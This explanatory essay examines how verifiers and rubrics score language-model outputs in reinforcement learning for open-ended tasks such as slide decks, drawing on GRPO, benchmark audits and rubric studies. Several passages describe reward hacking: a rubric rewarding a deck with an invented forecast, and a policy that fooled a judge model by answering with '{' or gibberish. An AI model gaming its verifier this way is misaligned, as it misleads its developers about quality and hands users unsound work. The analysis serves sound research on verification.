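# Specifying good solutions and mistakes for verifiers in open-ended tasks

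## What does a verifier for an open-ended task have to cover?

A verifier scores a language model's output during training. It can be a program, a second language model that acts as a judge, or both. Developers use verifiers in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts it so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. The current wave of this work began with mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and AI companies have since extended it to office work. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI, and they mention making slides from a brief among the kinds of task in growing demand.

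Making a slide deck is an open-ended task: many different decks could serve the same brief well, so there is no single correct deck to compare them with. A brief's solution space is the set of all good outputs for it, and a failure mode is a recurring kind of mistake that makes an output worse. A complete verifier for decks would have to give credit everywhere in the solution space and withhold it for every failure mode, including in kinds of decks that nobody had imagined when the verifier was written.

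### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a distribution over outputs, so for a given brief, some decks are more likely than others. In each round of training, the policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is called a rollout. The verifier gives each rollout a score, called the reward. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward rollouts less likely, and the next round uses other tasks.

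"High" needs a point of comparison. Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model and compares each rollout with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

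Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage changes the policy more, within limits set by the algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the method popular, describes training steps of 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. During training, the version of the model trained only on rule-based checks went from solving 15.6% of problems from a mathematics competition on the first attempt to 77.9%.

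Quality affects this formula only through the reward. Training reinforces a rollout that scores higher than the others for the same task, whatever the reason for its higher score. If all of them score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a deck has a correct estimate on slide 4 and a made-up number on slide 7, training makes both more likely or both less likely.

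### Checking an answer and checking a deck

A verifier for mathematics can be very short. *DeepSeek-R1* had the model put its final answer in a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against a set of test cases. The developers did not use learned scoring models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs. They did use them for general requests, where no rule was available.

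Even comparing a final answer with the correct one goes wrong more often than one might expect. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Adding a full stop after the answer was sometimes enough to make a checker reject it. One checker also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted answers that were off by one.

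A verifier makes a false rejection, or false negative, when it refuses credit for something good, and a false acceptance, or false positive, when it gives credit for something bad or missing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of each. On a probability problem whose correct answer was 448/15625, a rule-based checker marked 0.028672 wrong, though it is the same number. On another problem, a sum that comes to −50, a judge model gave credit to a malformed solution that had miscopied the sum. Over 500 problems, the rule-based checker falsely rejected 52 answers and falsely accepted none, while the judge model falsely rejected 81 and falsely accepted 168. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also finds that, with some exceptions, rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting, and language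 models that judge answers mostly err by accepting.

All of these mistakes are about questions with a definite answer, such as whether 0.028672 equals 448/15625, and a better program would get them right. Before a verifier can grade a deck, someone has to decide which questions it should check.

The usual way to do so is a rubric: a weighted list of criteria for one task, each of which a judge marks as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the arithmetic. They worked at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, so they had some interest in the method's success. The score is

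score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

so that it runs from 0 to 1. Checking a final answer in mathematics is then simply a rubric with one criterion. Their own rubrics, for questions in medicine and science, had between 7 and 20. Some of these were presence criteria, which reward an output for containing something, such as a particular fact. Others were absence criteria, which reward it for being free of a fault; Gunjal and colleagues call them pitfalls and phrase them positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that a clean answer earns the points and a faulty one forfeits them.

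Gunjal and colleagues say that a good rubric should have "comprehensive coverage": it should span accuracy, coherence, completeness, style and safety, and name the frequent or dangerous errors. Coverage in this sense is the share of what matters in a task that the verifier checks, so a rubric that covers one task well may miss much of what matters in another. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on one fixed list of general criteria for all questions, it did worse than models trained on rubrics written for each question. They attributed this to the requirements and common errors that the general list missed.

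Programs can count the slides in a deck and confirm that the file contains a chart. A judge has to decide whether the chart supports the recommendation, and the reward is then only as good as the judge and its list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this strong dependence on the verifier's quality as a drawback of extending reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers. The reward can be wrong because the judge misreads the deck or because the list contains the wrong criteria, and the two problems are easy to confuse. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge fixes only the misreading.

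### Ten good decks and dozens of mistakes

Brendan Foody is the chief executive of Mercor, which recruits lawyers, bankers, doctors and other professionals to write tasks and verifiers for AI laboratories. In a 2026 talk, published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he used the slide deck to explain why this work is hard. He said that whoever builds the verifier has to know the ten different decks that could be good and the dozens of mistakes a deck could contain, then build "a comprehensive verifier" that captures all of it. He compared the verifier to the rubric a professor writes before grading essays, and contrasted this with mathematics, where the model can learn from whether it got the right answer.

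Foody sells a solution to this problem. He said that customers pay $2,000 per task and that some labs buy perhaps 50,000 tasks a month. His claim that in most fields only humans can measure what the best models can do deserves some suspicion, because he is also describing demand for his product. His statement of the problem deserves less suspicion, since it holds no matter who writes the verifier. The ten and the dozens are figures of speech, and he gave no count of either.

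Crediting good solutions and catching mistakes can conflict. A criterion such as "the recommendation comes early" catches slide decks that bury their point, but it also penalises a good deck that holds its point back for a reason. Removing the criterion gives credit to the good deck, but also to the muddled ones. Adding criteria therefore doesn't automatically make a verifier better, since a solution can lose credit on each one as well as gain it.

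Elsewhere in the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody gives a more exact standard. If a model makes 100 rollouts, the rubric should rank them as humans would. Meeting this standard doesn't require mapping the whole solution space, and it might be enough for GRPO, which only compares rollouts from the same group, so a verifier can safely overlook a mistake that the policy never makes. But the policy changes during training. It moves towards whatever the verifier scores too highly, and a rubric that ranked the first hundred decks correctly may misrank the hundred that the policy produces a thousand steps later. The standard also assumes that human experts would agree on a ranking.

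### What makes a task easy to verify

How far they agree bears on a more general proposal. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the more easily a task can be verified, the more easily developers can train AI to do it, and he calls this "verifier's law". He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what the good solutions are.
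- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: the verifier can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The word "law" overstates the evidence for this. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could have counted against his claim. The five conditions are still useful as a checklist, and a slide deck does badly on most of them.

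The best figures come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the products include slide decks, spreadsheets and documents. Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work and ranked them, often weighing structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. That figure covers every kind of product, and agreement on decks alone could be higher or lower, but it is far enough from consensus on what the good solutions are that decks fail the test of objective truth. Each comparison also took more than an hour on average, so a deck with a human grader fails on speed and scale as well. Grading a single training step of the size DeepSeek used, 512 rollouts, would take a panel of such experts weeks.

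A judge model restores speed and scale but puts the fourth condition in doubt. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agreed with each other. They do not consider it a full substitute for the experts. The 66% figure also comes from grading finished work by models that had not trained against the grader, so it gives little idea of how reliable the grader would be as a source of reward.

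A deck meets the fifth condition better than a mathematics problem does. A rubric scores each deck between 0 and 1, rather than just marking it right or wrong like an answer in mathematics. These scores make decks easy to rank, though the ranking may not be correct.

Wei argues that people can make a task more verifiable by doing work in advance that makes every later check quick. An answer key does this for mathematics, and a good set of test cases does it for code. A rubric also makes a slide deck easier to check, but it helps less. The deck is more like Wei's task "name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous Dutch players helps but many answers would still take work to check. He also observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. The same applies to a deck full of figures, since a model can write a plausible number in an instant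 but a judge has to trace it to a source.

### An invented example: whether to close a plant

In an invented example, the brief is to make ten slides advising a company's board on whether to close a plant. The verifier's author has written a rubric with four criteria, and the policy has made three decks.

| Criterion | Weight | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its recommendation by slide 2 | 3 | met | met | not met |
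| States the correct closure cost | 3 | met | met | met |
| Includes a chart of the plant's output | 2 | not met | met | met |
| Names three risks | 2 | met | met | met |
| Score | | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Deck A is sound and lacks only the chart. Deck C is also sound, but it doesn't give its recommendation until slide 9. A presenter might choose that order if they expected the board to resist and wanted it to see the figures first. Deck B meets all four criteria, but it contains a demand forecast that the model made up. A board that relied on that forecast could close a plant it should keep, so Deck B is by far the worst of the three.

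The mean score is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.125, so the advantages are about −0.27 for Deck A, +1.34 for Deck B and −1.07 for Deck C. Training therefore makes decks like B, with its invented forecast, more likely and makes the two sound decks, A and C, less likely. All twelve of the judge's verdicts are correct, and a more capable judge with the same rubric would return the same scores. The rubric's list causes both the false acceptance of Deck B and the false rejection of Deck C.

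Changing the details of the algorithm does not fix the problem, because the signs and order of the advantages stay the same. Hugging Face's course on the method uses a slightly different standard deviation, which would give −0.22, +1.09 and −0.87. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes leaving out the division, because it gives some questions more influence than others depending on how much their rollouts vary; the advantages would then be −0.03, +0.17 and −0.13. Where the division remains, it also makes small gaps count as much as large ones, so scores of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.97 would give the same advantages as 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7. A rubric that is right about nearly everything can therefore still affect training just as strongly through the little it gets wrong. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. When a policy keeps raising its score this way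 without any gain in quality, researchers call it reward hacking.

Once somebody notices the forecast, they can easily fix the rubric by adding a fifth criterion, "contains no invented figures", with a weight of 4. If the judge can tell when figures are invented, Deck A now scores 0.86, Deck C 0.79 and Deck B 0.71, with advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training then favours Deck A, which is sound, and discourages Deck B, which is bad. Deck C is as sound as Deck A but still gains nothing, because the rubric's author assumed that a good deck gives its recommendation early.

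## Can all the good solutions be specified in advance?

An author who thought of decks like C could rewrite the criterion about slide 2, but a short brief leaves so many choices open that nobody is likely to think of every good deck.

### Counting the decks

The plant-closure brief specifies the number of slides, the question and the audience. Whoever makes the deck still has to choose an argument, the findings that support it, the form of each finding, the order, and how much to assume the board knows. Suppose there are three sound arguments: the plant's costs, falling demand, and better uses for the money. Suppose also that only six of the twelve relevant findings fit, and that each of the six could appear as a chart, a table or a sentence.

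| Choice | Options | Possible decks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Line of argument | 3 | 3 |
| Which six of the twelve findings | 924 | 2,772 |
| Chart, table or sentence for each finding | 729 | 2,020,788 |
| Recommendation early or late | 2 | 4,041,576 |
| Board knows the plant well or hardly at all | 2 | 8,083,152 |

The six findings can also come in 720 different orders, which brings the total to about 5.8 billion decks, not counting differences in wording or colour. Most of these decks would be poor, since some findings don't support some arguments. But if only one in a thousand of the eight million decks counted before ordering were good, there would still be about 8,000 good decks. The inputs are invented, but other plausible inputs would also give far more decks than anyone could list. The "ten different decks" in Brendan Foody's talk therefore only make sense as ten kinds of deck.

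Some graders compare the model's output with a reference solution, as in a spreadsheet environment that Barber and Denain describe. This suits a pivot table, because revenue by region has one correct set of totals. But a reference deck would be only one of 8,000 good decks, and a verifier that rewarded similarity to it would mark down nearly all the others.

### Conditions instead of examples

One could reply that a verifier needs only the conditions that good decks share, not a list of good decks. For example, a check on a sorting program confirms that the output contains the same items as the input and that they are in order. Every correct output meets both conditions and every wrong one fails at least one, however many outputs there are. A rubric is also a list of conditions, so a large solution space isn't an obstacle in itself.

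Thais Castello Branco, whose company Taste Labs sells AI developers data on design and other matters of taste, applies this idea to web pages. In her talk, published as *Ending AI Slop* (2026), an agent has to build a new page in a company's established style. The grader checks whether the page matches the brand's colours, typography and textures, not how closely it resembles the existing page. A page that combines these elements in a way the company's designers never tried can still get full credit. She offered this as an illustration and reported no training results.

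The method only works if every good solution meets every condition. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, test for this in software by imagining competent developers who have read the task but have seen neither the checks nor the original solution. The checks are too strict if they would fail any reasonable, correct fix that one of these developers might write.

The rubric for the plant closure does badly on the same test. "Contains no invented figures" is safe, because no competent consultant would want to break it. "States the correct closure cost" is nearly safe, though a careful consultant might give a range if the cost of cleaning up the site is unknown. "Names three risks" would penalise a deck about a plant with two serious risks, or push its author to pad the list. "Includes a chart of the plant's output" and "gives its recommendation by slide 2" each describe one way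 to make a good deck, and Decks A and C lost their marks on these two criteria.

Authors write such criteria because a judge can check them easily. Decks A and C share a more abstract quality, something like "the board can tell what it should decide and why". That condition doesn't dictate how to structure the deck, but a judge has to read the whole deck and form an opinion to apply it. The author could instead keep the slide 2 rule and add an exception for decks that build towards their recommendation on purpose. But the author would have to think of such decks in advance, which conditions were supposed to make unnecessary.

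Conditions also get weaker as they cover more kinds of good deck. Castello Branco points out that the same slide can be excellent for a startup and wrong for a finance firm. Any style condition that suits both companies will capture little of what makes a slide good for either. She adds that taste changes over the years and that good creative work sometimes deliberately breaks a rule, so a condition that fits every good deck today may not fit them all later.

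### Is a slide deck a "wicked" problem?

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued that for some problems, which they called "wicked," nobody can list or fully describe all the potential solutions. Their examples came from public policy, such as where to build a freeway or how to reduce crime. Someone can always propose another way to reduce crime, and planners cannot prove that they have considered every option. Rittel and Webber also held that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false, and that nobody can state such a problem fully before having ideas about how to solve it.

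Deciding whether to close the plant looks like a wicked problem, but making the slide deck about it is less wicked. There are finitely many ways to colour the pixels on ten slides, so in principle one could list every possible deck. Rittel and Webber thought that every serious attempt at a wicked problem has lasting consequences, whereas a presenter can easily redraft a bad deck. They also said that wicked problems have no natural stopping point, but work on a deck has to stop in time for the meeting.

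A slide deck recommending what to do with a plant is open-ended because the decision itself is. The best choice might be to sell the plant to its managers, but a rubric that required the deck to recommend either closing the plant or keeping it open would reject a deck that proposed this. More careful wording wouldn't have helped, because the rubric's author had considered only two options.

Rittel and Webber supported their claim with examples but did not prove it. They were also writing about planners, who have to find a solution, while a verifier only has to recognise one. A board member who would never have thought of the sale can still see that it is a good idea. So their argument suggests that we can't write down all the good solutions in advance, but a judge may still be able to recognise a good deck.

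### Correct code that fails its tests

Good solutions can be hard to specify in advance even in software, where vague goals are less of a problem. A computer runs the tests, so no judge can misread the work. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public software projects, the model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and it writes a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests grade the patch. These tests come from the human change that originally fixed the fault, so their authors wrote them to confirm that particular fix.

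OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The total breaks down as follows:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of one implementation.
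- In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model did not consistently solve them over 64 attempts, so problems with unfair tests would be overrepresented among them. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark if none of the unaudited problems had the same fault.

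One of the audited problems concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The description says that the tool ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, and should display them. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description. A patch that displays the type hints correctly but gives its function another name fails before the tests run. The rule about slide 2 has the same flaw, since someone solved the problem one way and the check then required that way. In another problem, the original change repaired three faults and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one.

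Careful screening had not caught these problems. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500, partly to remove tests that were too specific. Passing such a test can also mean that a model remembered details it wasn't given. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter name that the problem didn't state, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes.

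OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by software agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

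These totals include tasks whose tests are too lenient and let incomplete work pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding them leaves about 23% to 25% of all tasks, which have tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, or misleading descriptions. Any of these faults can fail a model that followed the instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the audit in which the description specifies one space and the hidden test expects two.

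Aggarwal and Hu studied only overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models thought that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks where earlier evidence showed whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro, though they could not measure its error rate on Pro.

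They then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, of which 61% now passed. A weaker test passes more patches whether or not the original was unfair, so the patches that now passed were not necessarily all correct. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the ones they inspected were incomplete fixes. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their figure as an upper bound. Even so, the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests had been rejecting correct work.

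Except for the regrading, all of these figures count tasks. Datacurve, a company that promotes a rival benchmark, counted solutions instead. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), it had a language model judge patches for 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and found that the tests rejected correct ones 24% of the time. It reported a rate of 1.1% for its own benchmark. Datacurve has an interest in that comparison, but the 24% is broadly in line with the audits by people who weren't promoting an alternative.

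Adding tests can cause a verifier to reject more valid solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that strengthens the tests in SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong patches. It assumes that a correct patch must pass the original tests, an assumption that OpenAI's audit contradicts. The system includes a step meant to keep new tests from depending on the original fix, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recounts that its developers still found new tests that did in 53 of the 500 problems, and had to revise or remove them. Some checks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for operating a computer, also reject valid ways of reaching the goal.

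### Correct answers in mathematics

A mathematics problem with a single answer still has many correct responses, as Xin's rewritten answers showed. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four training datasets. GPT-4o's judgments of correctness served as the reference, and they closely matched human annotators' judgments on a sample.

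Answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one of the better checkers rejected 53% of correct answers. The rules sometimes failed to match equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". This happened more often with stronger models, because they solved harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms. So a checker that seems adequate early in training may reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

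False rejections become more common as the form of the answer becomes freer. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of about 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini had judged correct, and it did worst on lists and text. The exact rate deserves some caution, because the paper used the comparison to promote a new model-based checker and treated Gemini's judgments as correct.

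Proofs can vary even more, much as slide decks do, because two valid proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes verifiers that reject valid proofs for leaving out routine steps. One verifier rejected a proof for constructing a standard mathematical object from closed intervals instead of open ones, though both constructions give the same object.

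Letting a language model judge the answers recovers some of the lost credit. Huang and colleagues checked answers with a rule first, then had a small model recheck only the answers the rule rejected. A policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0% with the rule alone. They then trained the small model to judge more accurately. It did better on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 rounds of training the policy learned to get credit by answering with a single "{" or gibberish. Another judge, which gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, remained reliable throughout training.

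The policy fooled the judge and the training run collapsed, even though the judge saw only answers that a reliable rule had already rejected. There is no such rule for checking whether a deck's argument is sound, so a verifier must rely on a judge for most of what matters if it is to accept unfamiliar good decks.

### Stating requirements by function

A test can avoid the `get_annotation` mistake by checking what the program does rather than how it does it. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier on this principle for small interactive web applications, which are nearly as open-ended as slide decks. Each rubric item describes something a user would notice, so any code that produces that behaviour can earn the credit. Some items concern the page when it first loads, such as whether it shows the right default values. Others concern what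 happens next, such as whether a panel opens when the user clicks a button.

An application with an invalid format or faulty source code scores 0, and one that would fail when run scores 0.1. Any other application scores more than 0.2 and up to 1.0, depending on which requirements it violates and how badly. Training with this scoring system raised the model's pass rate on one benchmark of web applications by 14.4 percentage points, to 41.25%. The gain doesn't measure the value of functional requirements alone, because Jin and colleagues also changed the training algorithm to put more weight on the parts of the code responsible for a fault.

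The drawback is that the verifier has to determine whether the application behaves as required. A program can instantly check for a function called `get_annotation`. In this system, a language model reads the source code and infers what would happen when a user clicked the button, and it can infer wrongly. Aggarwal and Hu found another problem when they loosened tests. One test had required a particular file path, and the looser version accepted any absolute path that named the right tool, including incorrect paths.

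For a deck, a functional version of the slide 2 rule might be "a board member who reads the deck will know what it recommends and why". This accepts Decks A and C, and it would accept a good deck of a kind that nobody had imagined. But a developer can't convene a board for each of 16 rollouts, so a judge model has to predict the deck's effect on a board, and such judges were unreliable on finished office work. The functional criterion removes a false rejection that the list caused, but it gives the judge more room for error.

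### Narrowing the brief

The other remedy is to keep the criteria and change the brief to match them. If the brief tells the model to give its recommendation by slide 2, the criterion is fair, and a deck like C has ignored an instruction. Castello Branco similarly says that "on brand" is easier to define than "great". PresentBench, a benchmark for slide decks, also relies on tightly specified briefs.

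In the plant-closure example, a brief could name the line of argument, supply the six findings in order, call for an early recommendation and describe what the board knows. This would reduce the eight million possible decks to 729, which differ only in whether each finding appears as a chart, a table or a sentence. If the brief specified that too, only one deck would remain, apart from differences in wording and layout, and checking it would be almost as easy as checking a sum.

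SWE-bench Pro shows how this can go wrong. To make its tests fair, its developers added a section of requirements to each task, drawn from the original fix. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post reporting a model-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, these sections often go far beyond what a solution needs to pass, specifying implementation details that no test checks. They also leave out some of what the tests do check, since Aggarwal and Hu still flagged 35% of the tasks. Writing down every assumption behind a set of tests is hard even with the tests and the original fix at hand. Aggarwal and Hu leave it to later work to measure how many more tasks models would solve if their briefs included the missing requirements.

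A narrow brief also changes what the model practises. When the brief specifies the order of the slides, every rollout that follows it has the same order, so the policy can't learn from the reward which order suits which board. The policy learns to carry out a detailed plan, but a user who asks for ten slides on whether to close the plant needs a model that can also make the plan, and may have turned to a model for that reason.

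Jin and colleagues face this problem too, since they expand each user's request into a fuller specification before the policy sees it. A developer could try varying the briefs, so that some require an early recommendation and others a late one. The policy would then learn to make both kinds of deck, but the person writing the brief would still choose between them.

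## Can all the common mistakes be specified in advance?

Narrowing a brief rules out many good decks, but it does much less to limit the mistakes a model can make. Even if the brief supplies the argument, findings and slide order, the model can still misquote a figure or use text too small to read. The verifier's author therefore has to consider mistakes separately, and Foody's mention of "dozens" suggests that a list of them might be manageable.

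### Twenty-seven kinds of badly designed slide

One of the most careful attempts at such a list comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SlideAudit*. The researchers held three workshops and drafted 14 categories of design flaw. Sixteen design students then applied the draft to example slides, criticised it, and looked for subtle flaws that might escape an automated checker. A professor with more than 30 years' experience in visual communication reviewed the result. The final list has 27 categories under five headings:

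- Composition and layout (9 categories), such as misaligned elements or text that runs off the slide.
- Typography (6), such as badly chosen font sizes.
- Colour (3), such as too little contrast between text and background.
- Imagery (4), such as stretched or blurred pictures.
- Animation and interaction (5), such as animations that play in the wrong order.

Thirteen of the 27 mistakes were missing from the first draft, including "excessive text density", a familiar fault in slides.

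To test whether models could find the flaws, the researchers collected 600 slides and made three altered versions of each, for example by moving titles out of line, which gave 2,400 slides. Three trained annotators marked each slide's flaws from a fixed list, and a flaw counted if at least two chose it. Their agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So even with the list, people often disagreed about which flaws a slide had.

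The researchers could test the models on only 19 of the categories, because the other eight involve animation or several slides at once. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws that the model reports, and has a maximum of 1. On a sample of 200 slides, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 0.476 and 0.655, depending on the model and the prompt. In a further test, GPT-4o scored 0.331 when its prompt included 70 sample critiques.

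Newer models are better at detecting at least the most obvious faults. *ReDeck* (Tian, Zeng et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored 0.87 at telling slides with layout faults from clean ones, and between 0.80 and 0.89 on four specific faults: clipped text, clipped images, overlapping elements and elements beyond the slide's edge. But *ReDeck* used different slides from SlideAudit, and human raters agreed on these faults far more often than on the SlideAudit categories, so some of the improvement probably comes from an easier test. Model judges can still miss severe faults. *AeSlides* (2026) describes one that approved a slide with badly overflowing content and too much empty space.

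Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their list was complete by looking at problems that the models had reported but that fitted none of the categories. They found no new kind of design flaw. This is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because the models missed many of the flaws on it. They also treated grammar errors as out of scope.

### Faults in the content

A deck could avoid all 27 flaws and still give the wrong closure cost, rest its recommendation on weak evidence, or explain basic accounting to a board of accountants. Deck B's invented forecast would pass too. The category closest to a weak argument is "content logical flow issues", one of the eight that the researchers left out of their tests.

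Tian and colleagues used a broader list. Their system turns documents into slides and revises them with the help of a library of 237 checks, covering content as well as design. Before settling on the library, they labelled 264 failures from early runs by hand:

| Kind of failure | Failures found | Share | Checks in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 72 | 27.3% | 37 |
| Missing content | 52 | 19.7% | 22 |
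| Visual style | 41 | 15.5% | 85 |
| Narrative | 38 | 14.4% | 44 |
| Incorrect content | 31 | 11.7% | 33 |
| Unfaithful to the source | 17 | 6.4% | 16 |
| None of these | 13 | 4.9% | 0 |

Layout and visual style together account for 43% of the failures, so a list covering only design would have missed most of them. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept their six headings if no more than 5% of failures fell outside them, and the headings only just passed. The checks could still miss some failures that fall under the headings, because a failure can belong under "incorrect content" without matching any of the 33 checks there.

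Adding more checks may not fix this, because the system already runs only three to five of its 237 in each round of revision. According to Tian and colleagues, running all of them would make the judge inconsistent, and it would keep finding different minor problems whose fixes conflict. GPT-4o's low score with 70 critiques in its prompt is also evidence against using many checks at once, although a model wrote those critiques and they may not have been very good.

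### Are virtues easier to list than faults?

Perhaps a verifier's author should concentrate on describing what makes a solution good, since the brief determines most of what a slide deck has to contain. A deck about closing a plant needs a recommendation, the cost of closure, the effect on the workforce, the main risks and perhaps a dozen other things, and the verifier's author can list these before seeing any decks. Tian and colleagues do something similar for decks based on scientific papers. They generate 20 multiple-choice questions from each paper, without looking at a deck, and score the deck by how many of them a model can answer from it.

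A list of required content also helps verifiers catch faults that are hard to see in the deck itself, such as a missing slide, because the remaining slides may look fine. *SlideLab* (2026) deliberately damaged decks to test which slide benchmarks would detect the damage, and found that one of them, PPTEval, had no measure for a dropped slide.

Rubric writers can't work out the possible faults from the brief in the same way. A deck can mislead the board by starting a chart's axis at 90%, by comparing the plant's worst year with a competitor's best, or by giving the cost of closing the plant without the cost of keeping it open. It can also be bloated with background the board already knows. Someone can always think of another example, which may help explain why rubrics tend to contain more presence criteria than absence criteria.

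But this argument assumes that each fault needs its own criterion. "States the correct closure cost" excludes every incorrect cost without listing them. An absence criterion can also cover many faults at once. "Contains no claim absent from the sources" would catch an invented forecast, quotation or competitor, even if its author hadn't anticipated any of these. It is a universal criterion, meaning that it applies to every claim in the deck.

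Universal criteria can work very well when a model edits an existing deck. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 183 editing tasks, such as changing the font of all the body text. A model could damage the deck in countless ways, but they are all covered by the rule that everything outside the request must stay as it was. A program can check this by comparing the files before and after the edit, and 157 of the tasks need no judge model. People still had to mark which objects each request covered, and in 32 tasks they had to allow for more than one reasonable reading. For example, a footnote might or might not count as body text.

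A new deck has no earlier version to compare it with. The nearest equivalent is its sources, but the criterion against claims absent from the sources is an imperfect check. Suppose the sources show that demand fell by 12% one year and recovered the next. A deck that reports only the fall meets the criterion, yet it misleads the board. The criterion also rules out dividing the closure cost by the annual savings to calculate how soon closure would pay for itself, because that result isn't in any source.

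The author could change the criterion to "contains no claim that the sources do not support", which would allow the calculation. "Leaves the board with no false impression" would also rule out omitting the recovery. Each version covers more faults than the last but gives the judge less guidance on what to look for. The broadest version, "contains no mistakes", covers every fault but leaves the judge to work out what counts as a mistake, which the list was supposed to specify.

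### Detecting the violations

Universal criteria are also harder to check than most presence criteria. A judge can confirm that a deck states the closure cost by finding one statement, but it has to check every claim in the deck to confirm that none are unsupported. Even a small chance of error on each claim adds up over the whole deck.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound claims and catches 80% of invented ones. If its errors are independent, a deck with 60 sound claims will pass only 30% of the time, while a deck with 59 sound claims and one invented claim will pass 6% of the time. The criterion still favours the fully sound deck on average. But a vaguer deck with only ten claims, all sound, will pass 82% of the time, so training on this criterion would encourage the policy to claim less. Even a perfect judge would pass a blank deck, which contains no unsupported claims. However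 good its universal criteria are, a verifier therefore also needs presence criteria.

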